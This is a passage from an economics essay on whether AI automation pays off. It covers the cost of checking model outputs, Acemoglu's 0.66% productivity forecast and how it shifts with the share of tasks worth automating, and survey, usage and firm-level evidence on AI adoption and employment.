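With $s$ at two-thirds, checking an answer to a one-hour task has to take less than 40 minutes to save the firm time. If it takes 15 minutes, the firm saves an average of 25 minutes per task. If the firm knew in advance which tasks the model would get right, it could skip the checking and save 40. So it matters whether a model is always right on two-thirds of tasks or right two-thirds of the time on every task, a question that Thompson and Saccocio raise but do not settle. The calculation slightly understates the savings, since many of the bad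 answers would need editing rather than a fresh start. When an answer costs a few cents, making the model 13 times cheaper saves almost nothing compared with 15 minutes of someone's pay.

Newer models may need less checking, but they still need some. In November 2026, Kelly Hong tested six of them, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard the organization expects of an employee. That standard is presumably higher than "minimally sufficient", and a model that falls short of it can still save an employee time.

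## Do economic forecasts and actual AI use bear the distinction out?

Svanberg and colleagues estimated the 23% for one technology at prices from around 2022, but Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used it to forecast that AI as a whole would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. His forecast depends heavily on the distinction between exposed work and work worth automating. Surveys and usage records now give some idea of whether that distinction matters in practice.

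### From 23% to 0.66%

The 0.66% is growth in *total factor productivity*, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labor and capital. Acemoglu calculates it with a version of Hulten's theorem, a rule from growth accounting. Under this rule, when a technology makes some tasks cheaper, productivity rises by those tasks' share of the economy times the average saving on them. If a task makes up 1% of the economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.1%.

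By MIT Sloan's account, Acemoglu concluded from earlier exposure research that AI could replace or assist with nearly 20% of US tasks. Multiplying this by 23% leaves about 4.6% of tasks that firms could profitably give to AI. The savings come from experiments in which researchers gave AI tools to workers. Labor costs fell by a little under 30%, and labor is about half of all costs, so the average saving is about 14.4%:

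$$0.20\times0.23\times0.144\approx0.0066$$

With the other inputs fixed, the forecast is proportional to the share of exposed tasks worth automating. Only the 0.66% in this table is Acemoglu's. The other results come from replacing the 23% with other shares.

| Share worth automating | Source of the share | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | Li and colleagues, firms acting on their own | 0.3% |
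| 23% | Svanberg and colleagues, main estimate | 0.66% |
| 49% | Svanberg and colleagues, bare-bones systems | 1.4% |
| 88% | Svanberg and colleagues, one system for the whole economy | 2.5% |
| 100% | Every exposed task | 2.9% |

The forecast changes eightfold depending on whether it uses 10.8% or 88%. But even if every exposed task were worth automating, the gain would be less than 0.3% a year, so disputing the 23% figure alone isn't enough to justify expecting AI to transform economic growth.

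### Can a figure for vision stand for all of AI?

The 23% estimate is for custom vision systems, so it is probably too low for tasks where a ready-made language model is good enough. It could be too high for tasks where someone has to check every answer, because Svanberg and colleagues did not include that checking.

The calculation also combines two kinds of automation. The 23% figure covers only tasks where a system could profitably replace the worker, while the experiments measured how much faster people worked with AI's help. The forecast therefore leaves out tasks where AI would be profitable only as an assistant.

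The forecast also covers ten years. In the simulations by Svanberg and colleagues, the share worth automating passes half by about 2034 if system costs fall by 20% a year, and a share of one half would raise the forecast to about 1.4%. Firms would not automate all of that work as soon as it became worthwhile, so 23% might still be a fair guess at the share automated after a decade. But that would be a guess about adoption, which Svanberg and colleagues did not measure.

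### What else the forecast leaves out

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity in four ways: by taking over tasks from people, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving tasks that machines already do, and creating new tasks. The 0.66% estimate covers only the first two. Acemoglu leaves out improvements to existing machines because, he argues, generative AI affects different tasks from earlier digital technology. That is reasonable for chatbots, but less so for AI in general. For example, a factory that replaces an old inspection machine with a better vision system gains productivity without taking any work from a person.

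Acemoglu points out that some new tasks could be harmful, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, and would raise GDP without making people better off. This is a good reason not to count every new task as a gain, but it doesn't justify counting the useful ones as zero. The forecast also leaves out faster scientific progress, which Acemoglu thought unlikely to matter much within ten years. That assumption was more plausible in 2024, when the working paper came out, than it is now.

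The exposure ratings and the savings both date from the time of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the forecast holds them fixed for a decade. Acemoglu argues that the savings might still be too high, because the early experiments involved tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective outcome for an AI system to learn from, and allowing for this lowers the forecast to 0.53%. Mertens and colleagues measured progress on text tasks, but they put all the necessary context into the prompt, so their results don't show whether AI can handle such tasks without being given the context.

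None of this is a fault of the formula. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same framework with other inputs, and starts from jobs in which generative AI could automate at least half of the activities. The 0.66% figure is too narrow as a forecast of what AI will do to the economy, and is more useful as an estimate of the savings from one kind of change, at the capabilities and costs of the early 2020s.

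### Do people use AI where the scores say they could?

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, ran four rounds of a national survey between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 US adults. They showed workers the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation, then asked which ones they did and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. Exposure scores accounted for 5% to 53% of the variation in adoption across occupations and 7% to 44% across tasks, depending on which score was used. Some of the scores are older than ChatGPT, which may explain the low ends of these ranges.

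Clerical workers used AI less than their exposure would suggest. Bick and colleagues think that modest technical skills, privacy rules and compliance requirements may hold them back. People with more freedom in how they work often used AI more than their exposure would suggest. For example, 70.9% of special education teachers and 49.0% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers adopted it, roughly twice the rates that common exposure scores predict, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a summary of the survey from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth.

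AI use also varies a lot among people in the same line of work. Adoption rates were above 20% in four out of five occupations, but above 70% in only one in six occupations and in no single task. If two people do the same task for similar pay, the price of AI relative to the value of their time is about the same for both, so price is unlikely to be why only one of them uses it.

The time it takes to learn AI might limit its use. Workers with more experience of AI used it for more tasks, and those whose jobs included a high-adoption task were more likely to use it for their other tasks too. This would make sense if learning to use AI takes a one-time effort that helps with many tasks. Suppose it takes ten hours to learn a tool that saves ten minutes a week on one task. The worker breaks even after 60 weeks, or after 12 if the same skill saves ten minutes a week on each of five tasks.

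Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared exposure with use more directly. By the 2023 ratings, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations, while Claude use covered 33%. The gap is real, but its size depends on how they counted, so the 33% should not be read as confirming the 23%. A task counted only if it showed enough work-related use, and it got half weight where people worked with Claude instead of handing the task over. An occupation whose workers used Claude on every task, but always as a helper, would score 50%. Work done with other companies' models didn't count.

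Chat records also usually omit the user's occupation, so a classifier has to label the task from the conversation alone. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations in one data set had been labeled as editing written materials, a task that O\*NET lists only for occupations employing 2.4% of workers. Most people who edit do so as part of another task, such as preparing a report. Estimates of which tasks people use AI for differed widely between the survey and three sets of chat records, with no two sources correlated above 0.4.

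Exposure scores seem to match actual AI use more closely when they are updated as the technology changes. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) had three language models rate the exposure of about 99,000 small pieces of work at four stages of AI, from older machine learning to agents. They then compared the scores with survey data from Bick and colleagues on adoption in 141 occupations. Exposure levels at the three generative AI stages correlated with adoption at 0.40 to 0.57. Increases in exposure between stages correlated more strongly, at 0.71 to 0.77, probably because they leave out what older systems could already do.

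Levels can still be informative, since the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.73 without any such adjustment. The newer scores also reflect some judgment about cost as well as capability. For two of the three ratings behind each score, Dominski and colleagues had the models give one answer for the technology alone and another allowing for economic, regulatory and organizational constraints, then used the more conservative answer. Even the best correlation, 0.77, leaves 40% of the variation in adoption unexplained.

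Exposure matches actual AI use more closely when countries are compared. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated exposure scores for 141 countries, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. A score 0.10 higher was associated with 12 times as much Claude use per person. But national income alone explains 77% of the variation in exposure, and people in rich countries have other reasons to use AI more, such as higher wages.

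### Why low use is hard to interpret

People use AI for less work than the exposure scores allow, as we would expect if much exposed work is not worth automating. But surveys don't distinguish between clerks who have never thought of trying AI, those whose employers forbid it, and those whose employers found it too expensive. Use may also be low because a firm is still reorganizing the work. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorizing drug refills, which the 2023 ratings count as fully exposed but which never appeared in their records of Claude use. Legal limits or pharmacy software seem more likely to explain this than the price of generating a few hundred words of text.

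Comparing chatbots with agents gives a little more evidence about cost. Lee and colleagues found that the tasks people set up agents for match measures of technical capability more closely than they match measures of chatbot use. They suggest that people set up agents only where they expect them to work reliably because setup takes effort, whereas trying a chatbot takes almost none. A fixed cost should affect behavior this way, though the cost here is people's time and nobody has put a dollar figure on it.

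### Does a lower price lead to more use?

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, had better data on price. They sampled a million exchanges from August 2025 in which business customers' software called Claude directly, which Anthropic charges for by the amount of text. In 77% of the exchanges, customers mostly delegated work to Claude instead of collaborating with it. Customers used Claude more for expensive tasks. Computer and mathematical tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common.

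This is presumably in part because long, complicated tasks are worth more to a business. After controlling for the type of occupation and for how people worked with Claude on each task, Appel and colleagues found that a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. At that rate, a 10% price cut would increase use by only about 3%. They call this result preliminary and conclude that capability and the value of automating a task matter more than the cost of using the model.

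Cost could still matter a lot, because the bill for using the model is only part of the cost of automation. If that bill makes up 5% of the total, and the rest goes on connecting systems, gathering information and checking answers, a 10% cut in the model's price lowers the total by only 0.5%. A 3% rise in use would then be a strong response to the change in full cost. The data also come only from businesses that had already decided to pay for Claude, so they can't be used to estimate how many others a high total cost had deterred.

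Appel and colleagues found signs of one such cost. Customers gave Claude much longer inputs for complex tasks, and each 1% increase in input length was associated with only 0.38% more output. A software company usually has its code in one place, but a plan for keeping an important client may depend on sales records and on what several account managers remember. A firm would have to collect all this before a model could use it. Better models may get more out of incomplete information, but someone still has to write down what only employees know.

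### How many firms use AI?

The rate of AI use among all US businesses rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey period ending October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which uses Census Bureau data. Use grew faster than businesses expected. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to early May, between 20% and 23% of businesses thought they would be using AI six months later. Figures from before November 2025 are not comparable, because the bureau then asked only about AI used in producing goods or services, and it now asks about any business function.

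Larger firms use AI more, as expected if adoption has fixed costs. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the October data by firm size, showing AI use at 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. This difference is much smaller than in the vision study, where almost nothing was worth automating even at a firm of 500. Small firms can buy a ready-made tool, and they count as users if one employee had a chatbot draft an advertisement in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyzes responses to the bureau's special AI questions from the winter of 2025–26, reports that 57% of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions.

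### Did the firms that adopted AI save labor?

Most firms say AI has not changed how many people they employ. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. In that survey, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years.

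A firm can save labor without cutting jobs if its staff get more done, but then it should notice higher productivity. The executives did expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years and cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is more than twice Acemoglu's figure in less than a third of the time. The two are not quite the same measure, though, because the executives seem to have meant output per worker, which can also rise when firms spend more on equipment.

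Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, combined an official survey of firms' technology use with monthly records of every wage payment in the country. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then compared firms that first reported using AI in 2023 with firms in the same industry that reported no use. Relative to those firms, the adopters' employment was about 6% below its earlier trend after two years and about 11% below it by late 2025.

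Adopters had hired fewer people but had not laid more off. In the occupations most exposed to AI, their employment fell about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations, so exposure scores helped identify where employment fell most. Wages did not respond. Dominski and colleagues found a similar pattern in US data from 2023 to 2026, where occupations with larger increases in exposure lost workers under 30 but showed no significant change in total employment.

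Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. A firm that plans to stay small might both hire less and buy AI tools. Two years is also a short time from which to project a trend. If fast-growing firms were more eager to try AI, some of them would probably have slowed down anyway.

The whole decline came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, whose employment was about 15% below trend by late 2025. Larger adopters moved jobs out of exposed occupations but kept their total employment on trend. In the vision study, by contrast, the largest firms had the most to gain. The technology is probably the main reason for the difference, since text and code generation accounted for nearly all the growth in Danish AI use, and a firm of 30 people doesn't have to build its own language model. Large firms may also find it easier to move people to other work.

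Adoption doesn't prove that AI was worth the money, either. About half of the Danish adopters said it had not yet been profitable, even as the share of surveyed firms using it rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025.
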